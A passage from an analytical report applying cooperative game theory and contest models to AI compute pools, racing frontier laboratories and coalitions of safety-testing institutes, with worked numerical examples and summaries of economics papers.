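At a price of 2, a pair can share one machine for 5, so no pair will pay more than that. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 15, which counts each member twice, so the three members together will pay at most 7.5. But serving all three costs at least 8, whether the third member uses another machine or waits until the third period.

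In this example, the core is empty at every price between 1 and 3. When machines are cheaper, each member can buy its own. When they are more expensive, sharing one machine saves so much that nobody wants to leave. A change in the price of chips can therefore make a pool unstable, even if its membership stays the same.

Atay and Trudeau prove more general versions of both limits. A core exists if a machine costs no more than the member of median urgency loses by waiting one period. It also exists if a machine costs at least as much as the total cost of delay in a single queue.

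They also give a stable division for cheap machines. Each member bears the cost of a machine plus one period of waiting, or of two periods of waiting, whichever is smaller. Suppose a machine costs 7 and the waiting costs of four members are 10, 8, 6 and 4 per period. The members then bear 17, 15, 12 and 8, which add up to 52, the lowest possible total. The two most urgent members each buy a machine and use it first. The other two pay nothing for the machines but wait until the second period.

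When a queue already exists, stability also depends on who benefits from an additional machine. The core can be empty if only the group that bought the machine may use it, but it is never empty if everyone in the queue moves up and the most urgent jobs were already first. When everyone moves up, a breakaway group has less to gain from buying a machine because outsiders get part of the benefit.

These results assume that every job takes the same time and uses one machine, so they fit frontier training poorly, as does the earlier queueing model.

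### How often the Shapley value is also stable

Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, tested what happens when members pool budgets to pay for projects they cannot divide. Owen's pricing method no longer guarantees a core in this case. In one example, a member alone earns nothing, any pair earns 10, and all three earn 12. Giving every pair at least 10 would take a total of 15, so the core is empty. The best stable outcome is for one pair to work together and earn 10, almost 17 percent less than all three would earn together.

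For their main experiment, Lee and colleagues created 30 artificial cases with 2 to 30 members. Each member had a 50 percent chance of having access to each of 50 possible projects. In half of the cases, a coalition could use all of its members' combined project allowances. In the rest, it could use only half of the combined allowance for any project open to two or more members.

A computer program then sorted the members of each case into coalitions to maximize the total value, using only coalitions with a core. It formed 146 coalitions of at least two members, and the researchers checked whether the Shapley value was in the core of each.

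| Members | Coalitions | Shapley value in the core | Largest shortfall, as a share of coalition value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 98 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 0.145% |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.057% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.130% |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.049% |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.232% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.201% |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.078% |
| Total | 146 | 118 | 0.232% |

The Shapley value was in the core for 118 of the 146 coalitions, but this total is high mainly because most of the coalitions were pairs. In a pair, the Shapley value splits the gain from cooperation equally, so it is in the core whenever the two gain by working together. It was in the core for only 20 of the 48 coalitions with three or more members, and for none of the 17 with seven to nine.

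The shortfalls were tiny, however. In a coalition worth €1 billion, the largest shortfall would let a breakaway group gain about €2.3 million. Setting up a new pool would probably cost governments more than that. In one six-member coalition worth 3,696, changing each member's Shapley payment by no more than about 4 was enough to bring the division into the core.

Lee and colleagues recommend the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the largest complaint of any group, then the next largest, and so on. If a core exists, the nucleolus is always in it. But it can be hard to explain to a finance minister, and calculating it for a large coalition requires knowing the value of a huge number of possible groups.

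Larger coalitions also had less room for a stable division of the benefits. Seven of the 17 coalitions with seven to nine members had a core with almost no slack, so a small change in a project's value could have left them with no stable division. None of the smaller coalitions had so little slack.

The experiment cannot show how often a core exists, because the program rejected coalitions without one. The experiment also included only one case for each combination of membership and pooling rule, and the program could prove that it had found the best result only with 16 or fewer members. The definition of stability covered groups that break away from their own coalition, but not members of two different coalitions who join forces.

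In these cases, splitting into smaller, stable coalitions lost little value. With eight members and full pooling, a single coalition was worth 5,609 but had no core, while two coalitions of four were worth a combined 5,606. The loss could have been much larger if the eight had needed a single machine that neither group of four could afford.

### What counts as a contribution

Members who agree to pay each other according to the Shapley value still have to measure what each one adds. Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, measured what each database adds when scientists use several to find new materials. The study doesn't cover bargaining, because databases have no interests and can't threaten to leave.

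Researchers used votes from seven databases to help rank groups of materials by their band gap, a property that matters in electronics. They tested all 128 possible combinations of databases ten times each and scored how closely the early rankings matched actual measurements, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The score was 0.695 with no databases, 0.737 with all seven and 0.851 with the best three. More members therefore helped only up to a point, because each database had one vote and the less suitable ones outvoted the better ones.

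Ackölf and Sparks then split one database in two and compared different ways of measuring contributions. A common method is to remove one member from the full group and measure how much the result falls. By that measure, all eight databases helped on average. But one of them had a Shapley value of −0.067, which means it made the rankings worse. Removing that database from the full group changed little because another database contained much of the same unsuitable data.

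The removal method can also undervalue useful members. If two institutes can each find the same flaw, and finding it is worth 1, removing either institute changes nothing, so the method credits each with zero. The Shapley value gives each 0.5.

But the Shapley value can reward duplication. Two of the databases produced identical rankings, and each had a contribution of 0.051. When the researchers gave one vote to each distinct ranking instead of each database, the contributions of these two fell to 0.032. A testing coalition would face a similar problem if two institutes used the same method and each had a vote on whether a model was safe.

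The value of a contribution also depends on the cost of producing it. In a second experiment, new calculations contributed 0.203, far more than any existing database. When the researchers charged for their computing time, the contribution fell to −0.15. It became positive again if two or three projects shared the cost. A member that brings an expensive test or machine can therefore look like the best or the worst contributor, depending on who pays for it.

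The eight-database comparison was exploratory, and the results concern only one kind of ranking task. They still show why members should agree on how to count duplicates and costs before seeing their own results, since afterwards each member will know which method favours it.

### EuroHPC and Canada's entry

EuroHPC had 38 participating states before Canada joined. Those states could form about 275 billion different groups, and a thirty-ninth member doubles that number. Nobody could work out what each group could achieve alone, so a pool of this size needs a rule for dividing benefits that is simpler than the Shapley value and doesn't require testing every possible breakaway group.

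EuroHPC has a budget of 8.2 billion euros and a network of 14 supercomputers and 10 quantum computers, according to TechSpot. The weighted votes it uses for some decisions resemble proportional shares.

Proportional shares also fit one of the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies her principle to AI and warns that a shared resource is unstable if members can take without contributing, or if their payments are unrelated to their benefits.

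Because the European Union also funds EuroHPC, a state's benefit need not match what its government pays, which makes EuroHPC less like a purely proportional pool. If the Union bargained like the 60-unit member in the first example, it could demand almost everything in return for its support. It has little reason to, because many participating states are EU members, and it wants to help their researchers and companies.

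European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Canadian companies will get privileged access to the European machines and that start-ups and research organisations will be able to take part. TechSpot gives no figure for Canada's payment, but the effect of a newcomer under each rule is easy to calculate.

If members share the benefits equally, Canada's joining would reduce each existing state's share from 1/38 to 1/39 of the total, or from 2.63 to 2.56 percent. Canada would have to increase the total value by 1/38 for the existing states to lose nothing. If value rises in line with the budget, Canada would need to contribute about 216 million euros.

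With proportional shares, the other members would lose no machine time even if Canada contributed less than that. Suppose it added 400 million euros, bringing the budget to 8.6 billion. A member with a 10 percent share would drop to about 9.5 percent, but its share would still be worth 820 million euros. If votes followed the same percentages, however, the member would lose some voting power.

Under the Shapley value, Canada's share would depend on whether its money lets the pool afford something it otherwise couldn't, such as a much larger machine. If it doesn't, Canada adds little beyond its own capacity.

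A new member can reduce the computing time available to existing members at first, because new machines take years to plan and build. If Canadian users took 2 percent of the time on fully booked machines before Canada's money had paid for new ones, a member that had 50,000 hours would be left with 49,000.

Governments may accept a temporary loss for reasons unrelated to computing. Von der Leyen has suggested making Canada the EU's first associate member, and the supercomputer agreement is part of that closer relationship. A state that values the wider partnership may accept a smaller share of the machines than it would in a pool that offered only computing time.

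## When a coalition competes for a prize against outsiders

Some coalitions compete with outsiders for a prize, such as the lead in AI or the largest share of a market. Each member decides how much to spend on winning based on how much of the prize it would get.

### Why two can beat eight

Economists often model this kind of rivalry as a contest in which a group's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Effort can be money, chips or staff time, and losers don't get it back. A group that puts in 30 units of effort against a rival's 10 has a 75 percent chance of winning.

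The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups can do worse. Each member supplies its own effort, but its share of the prize shrinks as the group grows, so it has more reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose a pair competes with a group of eight for a prize of 80, which the winners split equally. Each member of the pair would get 40, and each of the eight would get 10. Members choose their own effort, which costs 1 per unit. If the pair's total effort is P and the eight's is E, one more unit raises the pair's chance of winning by about E/(P + E)², or the eight's by about P/(P + E)². Members add effort until the next unit brings them no more than it costs:

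- for the pair, 40 × E/(P + E)² = 1
- for the eight, 10 × P/(P + E)² = 1

Both conditions hold only if P = 4E, so the pair wins 80 percent of the time. Each member of the pair spends 3.2, and each member of the group of eight spends 0.2.

Now suppose that costs rise with the square of effort, so a member that supplies s units pays s² and the next unit costs it about 2s. The next unit then costs a member of the pair P, because it supplies P/2, and costs one of the eight E/4:

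- for the pair, 40 × E/(P + E)² = P
- for the eight, 10 × P/(P + E)² = E/4

Multiplying the second condition by four gives the first with P and E swapped, so P = E and the two groups are equally likely to win. Each member of the pair still has four times as much to gain as each member of the group of eight, but rising costs stop it from supplying more than four times as much.

If every member of the winning group enjoys the whole prize, as with a shared military advantage, the 40 and the 10 both become 80. With the same rising costs, the conditions give E = 2P, and the eight win two thirds of the time. The larger group does better because members' stakes don't shrink as it grows, and it can spread the work so that each member supplies only the units that cost least.

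Esteban and Ray (2001) used both features in their reply to Olson, *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. They found that larger groups are more effective, however private the prize, if costs rise at least as steeply as the square of effort. The even odds above are the borderline case, in which the prize is wholly private and costs rise exactly as the square of effort. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups still do better once enough of the prize is shared, meaning that every member enjoys that part in full. For example, if costs rise with effort to the power of 1.5, the pair wins 61 percent of the time when the prize is wholly private, but the eight win more often than the pair once more than a fifth of the prize is shared.

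Evidence from outside AI also suggests that group size has no simple effect. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitor their community forests, and finds that medium-sized villages did much better than small or large ones. However, the villages were protecting their forests rather than competing for a prize.

### Setting contributions jointly

The eight lose in the first example because each member ignores what its effort is worth to the other seven. If the group decides together, it counts the full prize of 80 instead of one member's 10. If the pair also decides together, the conditions with constant unit costs become 80 × E/(P + E)² = 1 and 80 × P/(P + E)² = 1, so the odds are even. The other cases change in the same way.

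| Prize | Cost of each further unit | Eight's chance, members choose separately | Eight's chance, both groups choose jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | Constant | 20% | 50% |
| Split equally | Rising | 50% | 67% |
| Enjoyed in full by each member | Constant | 50% | 80% |
| Enjoyed in full by each member | Rising | 67% | 80% |

Joint decisions also raise total effort in the contest, from 8 to 40 in the first row. Each of the eight nets 2.5 instead of 1.8, but each member of the pair nets 10 instead of 28.8.

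A group can also get more effort from its members by giving bigger shares of the prize to those that contribute more. Bloch's (2010) survey of the theory, *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, describes how this can leave everyone worse off. If two equal groups can each choose how strongly to reward effort, both end up dividing the prize entirely by effort, although both would be better off if they both split it equally. With two groups of five, a constant cost per unit of effort and a prize of 100, each member nets 1 when both groups reward only effort, compared with 9 when both split the prize equally.

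### Which case fits AI compute

Members can divide the revenue from an AI service, so a pool that sells access resembles the cases with a split prize. Security and prestige may be closer to the cases with a shared prize, where each member gets the whole benefit. If a jointly built model helps to defend against cyberattacks, eight members can run it as well as two can. But a member benefits fully only if it can rely on keeping access, and governments sometimes block foreigners from using a model, as the American directive on Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

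Chips and electricity get more expensive as demand grows, but this favours a large group only if each member's costs depend mainly on its own purchases. Electricity fits this condition fairly well, because eight countries can draw on eight grids before any of them has to build expensive new power stations. Chips fit it less well, because if all members buy from the same few manufacturers, splitting the order among eight countries doesn't lower the price. Each member then pays roughly the same market price however little it buys, which is close to the constant-cost case that favours the pair.

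A compute pool is therefore most exposed to Olson's problem when its members split revenue, buy chips on the world market and contribute what they like. It can avoid the problem by writing each member's contribution into its founding agreement, but a commitment to membership alone wouldn't be enough.

The contest formula also gives small competitors generous odds. Under it, a group that spends a ninth as much as its rival still wins 10 percent of the time. In frontier training, a project needs a minimum amount of computing power, so such a group's chance could be close to zero.

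### Which alliances form

If two of three equally strong contestants form an alliance, the alliance wins two thirds of the time. But if the allies then compete with each other for the prize, each has a one in three chance of getting it, the same as without the alliance. Economists call this the paradox of alliance formation. The allies do even worse if they choose their own effort, because each leaves some of the work to the other.

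An alliance helps its members if their combined strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together. This can happen when two states can jointly afford a cluster that neither could build alone. Suppose a contestant's chance of winning depends on the square of its strength. If two of three equal contestants join, their combined strength of 2 counts as 4 against the outsider's 1. They win 80 percent of the time, so each gets the prize 40 percent of the time, up from a third when all three compete separately.

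When three contestants compete for a prize, the two weakest are likely to ally, according to work that Bloch surveys. If their strengths are 6, 5 and 2, the strongest wins 55 percent of the time when all compete separately. If the other two ally, the strongest wins 42 percent of the time and the middle contestant wins 50 percent, even though it must also beat its ally to get the prize.

Alliances can also benefit their members when the highest bidder always wins and nobody can spend more than its budget. Two weaker contestants may earn nothing separately but gain by pooling their efforts against a richer one. This model may fit a race to a single breakthrough better than a model in which each extra dollar slightly raises the chance of winning.

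If every contestant joins one coalition, nobody has to spend anything on beating the others. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, analyses when members would stay in such a coalition if the prize is worth less to each of them as the group grows. This depends on what the others do when one member leaves. The table gives results for five equal contestants and a prize of 100. In the middle row, the winners also spend resources fighting over how to divide the prize, so members of larger groups get less than an equal share.

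| Version | Each member, all five together | Member that leaves, if the other four stay together | Each of those four | Each contestant, all separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unit costs, equal split | 20 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| Constant unit costs, some fighting over the split | 8.9 | 79 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Rising costs, equal split | 20 | 37.5 | 11.7 | 12 |

In every row, a member gains by leaving if the other four stay together, because it gets the whole prize if it wins and faces a large group whose members do little. Sánchez-Pagés shows that, with constant unit costs, no alliance is stable if the remaining members always stay together.

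If one member's leaving would break up the whole coalition, that member compares the first column with the last and does better by staying. If the four remaining members can instead choose whether to stay together, the result depends on the row. In the middle row, they would rather separate and get 4 each than stay together and get 1.1, so a member that foresees this doesn't leave. In the top row, the four are indifferent, so one possible outcome is that they stay together and compete against a single outsider.

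More conflict over how to divide the prize can therefore help hold the full coalition together, up to a point. If the conflict becomes too intense, members would rather compete alone from the start. When five winners fight a full-scale contest over the prize, each spends 16 to defend an expected share of 20 and keeps only 4, the same as if all five had competed separately.

The bottom row uses costs that rise with the square of effort. *When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) found that, with such costs, the full coalition is the only outcome if contestants form groups one at a time and foresee each other's moves. A member that leaves also gets less if the remaining members set their contributions jointly. In the example, it would get 22.2 instead of 37.5.

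Sánchez-Pagés also finds that large groups may stop competing. With constant unit costs, a group makes an effort only if it has fewer members than the two smallest groups combined. An alliance of three that faces two lone rivals gives up because each ally's share of the prize is too small to justify the expense.

A middle-sized alliance can be less stable than either a smaller or a larger one. Bloch gives an example with ten contestants and a prize whose value to each member falls only slightly as more members share it. In this example, one alliance forms, everyone else competes alone, and any departure would break up the alliance. Alliances of two or of six to nine members are stable, but alliances of three, four or five are not. If the prize is worth 100 to a lone winner, each contestant nets 1 when all compete separately. Members net 1.8 each in an alliance of two, 0.6 in one of three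 and 2.7 in one of six. An alliance of three does badly because its members cut back their effort but still face seven rivals who compete hard.

Contestants may do better in several alliances than in one. Garfinkel, in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, assumes that the winning allies later fight each other over the prize. With ten contestants and a prize of 100, each nets 1 if all compete separately, 3 if they form five pairs, and 1.8 if they form two alliances of five. Free riding helps here because the pairs together spend only 20 on the first contest, compared with 90 when everyone competes alone. The pairs can be stable if members expect that one leaving would lead everyone to compete separately again.

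All these models treat effort as a waste to society. This overstates the waste in an AI contest, because the losers may still have useful data centres and AI models.

### When racing laboratories merge

Speed can be dangerous as well as expensive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing to develop AI that is better than the top human experts in every field. A company that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But slower development leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

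For three companies, Gan assumes that each gains 0.25 percent by arriving a month sooner because it gets its money earlier. Better odds of winning the contest add 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. A company that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) that all three would remove by waiting. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if a delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percentage points.

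In general, with N companies, the required cut is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for money, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.

| Companies | Gain from arriving a month sooner | Share of the hazard each counts | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
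|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 1/2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 1/4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 81% |
| 3, under a common limit | 0.25% | All | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

Going from three companies to two barely changes each company's private gain from speed. It has a larger effect on how much of the hazard each company takes into account, which rises from a third to a half. Under a common limit on capability research, no company gains a head start and together they take all of the hazard into account, so they go much more slowly.

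The comparison doesn't fully describe a merger, because Gan keeps each company's computing power the same when the number of companies changes. Two companies that merged their machines might develop faster than either did before. The table is also based on the assumption that the total hazard depends on companies' speed, not their number. If each project instead has its own fixed hazard, the required cut is 7.5 points with two companies, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four. A merger from four companies to three would then make each slightly more eager to race, though in Gan's calculations the total risk still falls because there are fewer dangerous projects.

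A coalition that leaves out some competitors reduces risk much less than a common limit does. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 percent, which is just over a quarter of the reduction from a limit that bound all three.

Cooperation on safety that leaves speed unrestricted also has a limited effect. If all three companies raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they race harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which requires audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race unchanged. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the race, because no company could get ahead. But companies might publish late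 or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the actual danger. The 75 percent probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the required cut for three companies is only 1.7 points, although they still go faster than they would under a common limit.

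### Helping an ally without merging

Allies can also keep separate projects and transfer resources to each other. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies two players that face a common adversary in separate sets of contests. One player can give the other part of its budget, some of the contests it would have fought, or both. For AI companies, this could mean giving an ally chips or leaving a market to it.

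In one of their examples, the adversary has a budget of 10. Player A has a budget of 4 and competes in contests worth 12, while player B has a budget of 16 and competes in contests worth 10. The adversary concentrates on A, its weaker opponent. By the model's formulas, A can expect to win contests worth 2.7 and B contests worth 9.6.

If B gives A 6.5 of its budget, A has 10.5 and B has 9.5. The adversary then gets the best return by spending everything against A, whose contests are worth more. A's expected winnings rise to 6.3, and B wins all its contests, which are worth 10. B gains from the transfer because the adversary stops competing with B.

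Shah and Marden prove that transferring only budget or only contests benefits both players in limited sets of cases. If the players can transfer budget and contests together, some transfer benefits them both in almost every case, though it may be small. If they care only about their combined winnings, all three methods can achieve the same maximum total.

The result requires the adversary to see the transfer before it divides its budget. If it didn't know that A had become stronger, it would have no reason to leave B alone. The model also has only two allies and one adversary. Their budgets are known and can be used only in these contests, and the allies can transfer any amount. The model leaves out two drawbacks of cooperating this way. A government that gives chips to an ally can no longer use them at home, and an AI company that leaves a market to a competitor may break competition law.

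## Which sizes are stable when everyone responds to everyone else

Outsiders lose when a coalition does well in a contest, but they usually gain when a safety-testing coalition does well, because they can read the published results and use the safer models. A testing coalition therefore has to keep members who would still benefit if they left.

### The two stability conditions

Let M(k) be what each member gets when a coalition has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. A size k is stable if it meets two conditions:

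- internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so no member gains by leaving alone
- external stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so no outsider gains by joining alone.

A member considering leaving looks at O(k − 1) because its departure would shrink the coalition by one. Both conditions cover one party acting at a time, whereas the core also covers groups that leave together.

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study cartels (Eichner and Pethig, 2013, *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and capital mobility*). Economists then applied them to environmental treaties, and most of the theory comes from that work. A state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, much like an institute that publishes a safety test.

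In the earlier example of a pool that shares one machine, outsiders get nothing, so O(k) is always zero. Members still gain in a pool of ten but would lose in a pool of eleven, so only ten meets both conditions.

### Ten institutes that publish everything

Suppose ten identical institutes test AI models and publish all their results. Each unit of testing is worth 1 to every institute, whichever one does it. Doing q units costs an institute q²/2, so its next unit costs about q.

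An outsider counts only its own benefit of 1 per unit, so it stops after 1 unit. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all of them, which is k per unit, so each member does k units. Total testing is then k² + (10 − k), and the payoffs are

M(k) = k² + 10 − k − k²/2

O(k) = k² + 10 − k − 1/2.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
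| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Each of the ten institutes would get 50 if they all joined the coalition and 9.5 if they all worked alone. But a member that left the full coalition would get 81.5, because the other nine would still do 9 units each.

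A member that leaves a coalition of k cuts its own testing from k units to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. The k − 1 members that stay each do one unit less, because their results now benefit one member fewer. Total testing falls by 2(k − 1), and the leaver loses that much benefit. Its overall gain from leaving is

(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A member of a coalition of size k stays only if (k − 1)(k − 3) is at most zero, so no coalition with more than three members is stable. This is because the amount a member saves by leaving grows roughly with the square of k, while the amount of testing lost when it leaves grows only linearly with k.

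In a coalition of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, assume that an indifferent party joins, which makes three the only stable size. Without that assumption, a pair is also stable, because a third institute gains nothing by joining.

A coalition of three captures only about 12 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. The ten institutes get 95 in total with no coalition, 143 with a coalition of three and 500 if all join, so a coalition of three raises the total by 48 out of a possible 405. By Karp and Simon's formula, the share captured is 45 percent with five institutes and 3 percent with twenty.

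Cheaper testing doesn't make the coalition larger. If every unit of testing cost half as much, each institute would do twice as many units and every payoff would double. The stable size would still be three, and the share would still be 12 percent. If the cost of the next unit rose faster and faster instead of steadily, the stable size would be at most two.

### How outsiders react to the coalition

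In this example, an outsider does 1 unit however much the coalition does, so it makes no difference whether the coalition moves first. The order of moves matters when extra testing becomes less valuable as more of it is done.

Suppose an additional unit of work is worth 1 at first, and its value falls by 0.01 with every unit anyone does. Each outsider then does 0.89 units when two institutes cooperate and 0.86 when three do. Because outsiders do less as the coalition grows, part of the members' extra work only replaces theirs, which makes joining less worthwhile. A member of a coalition of three gets 9.50 but would get 9.74 by leaving. A pair is still stable, since each member gets 8.55 but would get 8.26 if they separated. If the value falls by 0.1 per unit instead, even a pair breaks up.

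Outsiders can also react in the opposite way. Eichner and Pethig model countries that tax emissions while capital moves freely between them. When a coalition raises its tax, capital moves elsewhere and emissions move with it. In some versions of the model, outsiders respond by cutting their own taxes, and the stable coalition again has only two or three members. In others, outsiders raise their taxes too, and both a small coalition and one that contains every country can be stable. In one example with 100 countries, coalitions of 3 and 100 are stable, but no coalition of 4 to 99 is.

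Such support from outsiders is necessary but not sufficient for the full coalition to hold in this model. Full cooperation is also more likely to hold when there are fewer countries and their emissions do less damage, which is when they need it less.

For safety testing, which coalition sizes are stable depends on whether a coalition's work makes outsiders test more or less. An outside institute might skip a cyber test that the coalition has already run. But if buyers came to expect thorough testing from everyone, a developer outside the coalition might have to test more.

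### Institutes with different stakes

The ten institutes above are identical, unlike real ones. Eichner and Pethig think that assuming identical countries probably understates how hard it is to form a stable coalition. A small change to the example supports their view.

Suppose one large institute values each unit of testing at 5, perhaps because its country has many more AI users, while the other nine still value it at 1. All ten have the same costs. If each acts alone, the large institute does 5 units and the others do 1 each. The large one gets 57.5 and each small one gets 13.5.

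If the large institute and one small one form a coalition, each unit is worth 6 to the pair, so each does 6 units. The large institute's payoff rises to 82, but the small one's falls to 2, and it leaves. The same calculation for larger groups shows that a small institute always gains by leaving a coalition that includes the large one, while the large one always gains by joining a coalition of small ones. No coalition of any size is therefore stable if anyone may join, and three small institutes could stay together only by keeping the large one out.

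The pair would get 84 in total, compared with 71 when its members act alone, so the large institute could afford to pay the small one to stay. It could also do more of the testing itself. In this example, the small institute would otherwise leave because it has a fifth of the stake but is asked to do the same amount of testing.

### More than one coalition

If several coalitions can form instead of just one, nine of the ten institutes could divide into three coalitions of three. Each member would get 23.5, the same as it would get by leaving, and only 22 if it moved to another coalition. The tenth institute gets 27.5 alone and would get 26 by joining one of the coalitions. The arrangement is therefore stable, and it captures 36 percent of the possible gain, three times as much as a single coalition of three.

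The ten government members of the international testing network might therefore lose less than expected if they worked in small groups on different problems. This works in the example because every group publishes its results. If two groups ran the same tests, some of the gain would disappear.

Institutes can also belong to several groups at once, for example one for cyber tests and another for tests in different languages. Cohen (2026) models overlapping groups like these in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*. In this model, at least one stable arrangement always exists if any two agents get equal value from working together in a given group, but the groups in it may be small or unproductive. The model also assumes that agents get no benefit from groups they haven't joined, so the result doesn't carry over to published tests, which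 outsiders can use.

### What a leaver expects the others to do

The internal condition compares staying in a coalition with leaving it while the other members stay together. If a member expected its departure to end all cooperation, it would compare 50 from staying with 9.5 from leaving, and would stay in the full coalition. With that expectation, no member would leave a coalition of any size from two to ten.

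An intermediate possibility is that a leaver expects others to follow until nobody else gains by going. Karp and Simon mention a separate line of research on such "farsighted" parties. In the ten-institute example, the reasoning starts from three, which holds, and works upwards:

- Four doesn't hold, because a leaver gets 15.5 from the remaining three instead of 14.
- Five holds. If one member left, another would follow and three would remain. The leaver would get 15.5, less than the 17.5 it has.
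- Six and seven don't hold, because a leaver expects five to remain and would get 29.5, more than in either coalition.
- Eight holds, because departures would continue until only five were left, and 29.5 is less than 34.
- Nine and ten don't hold, because a leaver expects eight to remain and would get 65.5.

Eight members capture 76 percent of the possible gain, so this premise affects the result more than any other. It requires members to believe that one departure will lead to others, and that those who leave won't soon come back. The testing network gives some reason to doubt this. Its exercise on AI agents apparently went ahead without the United States, so any other member could reasonably expect the work to continue if it left too.

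### Karp and Simon's case for larger coalitions

Before Karp and Simon's paper, most researchers in this field agreed that a stable coalition is large only when cooperation brings little benefit. The earlier example of tests with a fixed cost fits this view, because a coalition in that example is stable only if losing one member would end its testing.

The stable size therefore depends on the cost of a test, which is again worth 1 to each of ten institutes.

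| Cost of a test | Stable size | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Nine institutes cooperate when the possible gain is only 15, but only two cooperate when it is 85. Lowering the cost from 3.5 to 1.5 leaves the group worse off, because two institutes can then test on their own.

Karp and Simon argue that such results depend on the cost curves earlier researchers chose. In one of their examples, countries can replace coal with gas or with solar power. The same arithmetic applies to a choice between a quick safety test and a thorough one.

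Suppose each of ten institutes can run a thorough test that costs 4.2 and is worth 1 to every institute. If this is the only test available, the stable coalition has five members and achieves half of the possible gain. Now suppose institutes can instead run a quick test that costs 0.6 and is worth 0.5 to every institute. A coalition of two is enough to make quick tests worthwhile. The thorough test costs 3.6 more and adds 0.5 per member, so a coalition switches to it only if it has at least eight members.

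A member of a coalition of eight gets 8 − 4.2 = 3.8. If it leaves, the other seven go back to quick tests and it gets 3.5, so it stays. The coalition of eight captures 80 percent of the possible gain. But a pair that runs quick tests is also stable, because a third institute would get 0.9 by joining and 1.0 by staying out. The pair captures only 15 percent of the possible gain, so the invention can help or hurt, depending on which of the two coalitions forms.

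Large coalitions of this kind are also fragile. If the thorough test costs 4.6 instead of 4.2, a member of a coalition of eight gets 3.4 and leaves. At a cost of 4.7, the switch to thorough tests requires nine members, and a coalition of nine is stable.

Karp and Simon prove a general version of this result. For any size up to full membership, some reduction in costs makes a coalition of at least that size stable, even if each extra unit of effort brings less benefit than the last. They conclude that an agreement may not need a way to punish nonmembers, contrary to what many economists had advised.

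Karp and Simon's proof shows what is possible, but the costs it requires can be peculiar. In the example of ten institutes that do as many units as they like, each member of the full coalition does 10 units at a total cost of 50. By Karp and Simon's measure, the smallest reduction that would keep all ten together lowers that cost by 31.5. In one version, each unit from the second to almost the ninth costs barely more than 1, so an institute acting alone would very nearly do those units anyway.

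Another way to keep a large coalition together is for testing to become cheap only after the ninth unit. For all ten institutes to stay, the cost of further units would have to rise so slowly that the tenth institute's entry raised each member's testing from 9 units to 73. Automated testing might have somewhat similar costs, because running more tests is cheap once an institute has written the software. But that keeps a large coalition together only if a slightly smaller one would not run the extra tests.

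### Coalitions that can keep outsiders from benefiting

A testing coalition that shares some findings only among its members gives them a reason to stay. Suppose outsiders get only part of the value of members' testing, while everyone can still read what outsiders publish. In the ten-institute example, a coalition of k then holds if the part that reaches outsiders is at most

(k + 1) / (2(k − 1)).

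For three members this limit is 100 percent, which is the earlier result. The stable size is four if 80 percent of the value reaches outsiders and seven if 65 percent does. At 60 percent, all ten institutes join. A coalition of any size holds if at least half of the value stays with its members, so they don't have to keep everything secret.

The stable size can be too large when outsiders get nothing. The pool that shares one machine grows past its most productive size because newcomers ignore the crowding they cause. When results are open to everyone, the coalition stays too small because members who leave ignore how much their leaving hurts the others.

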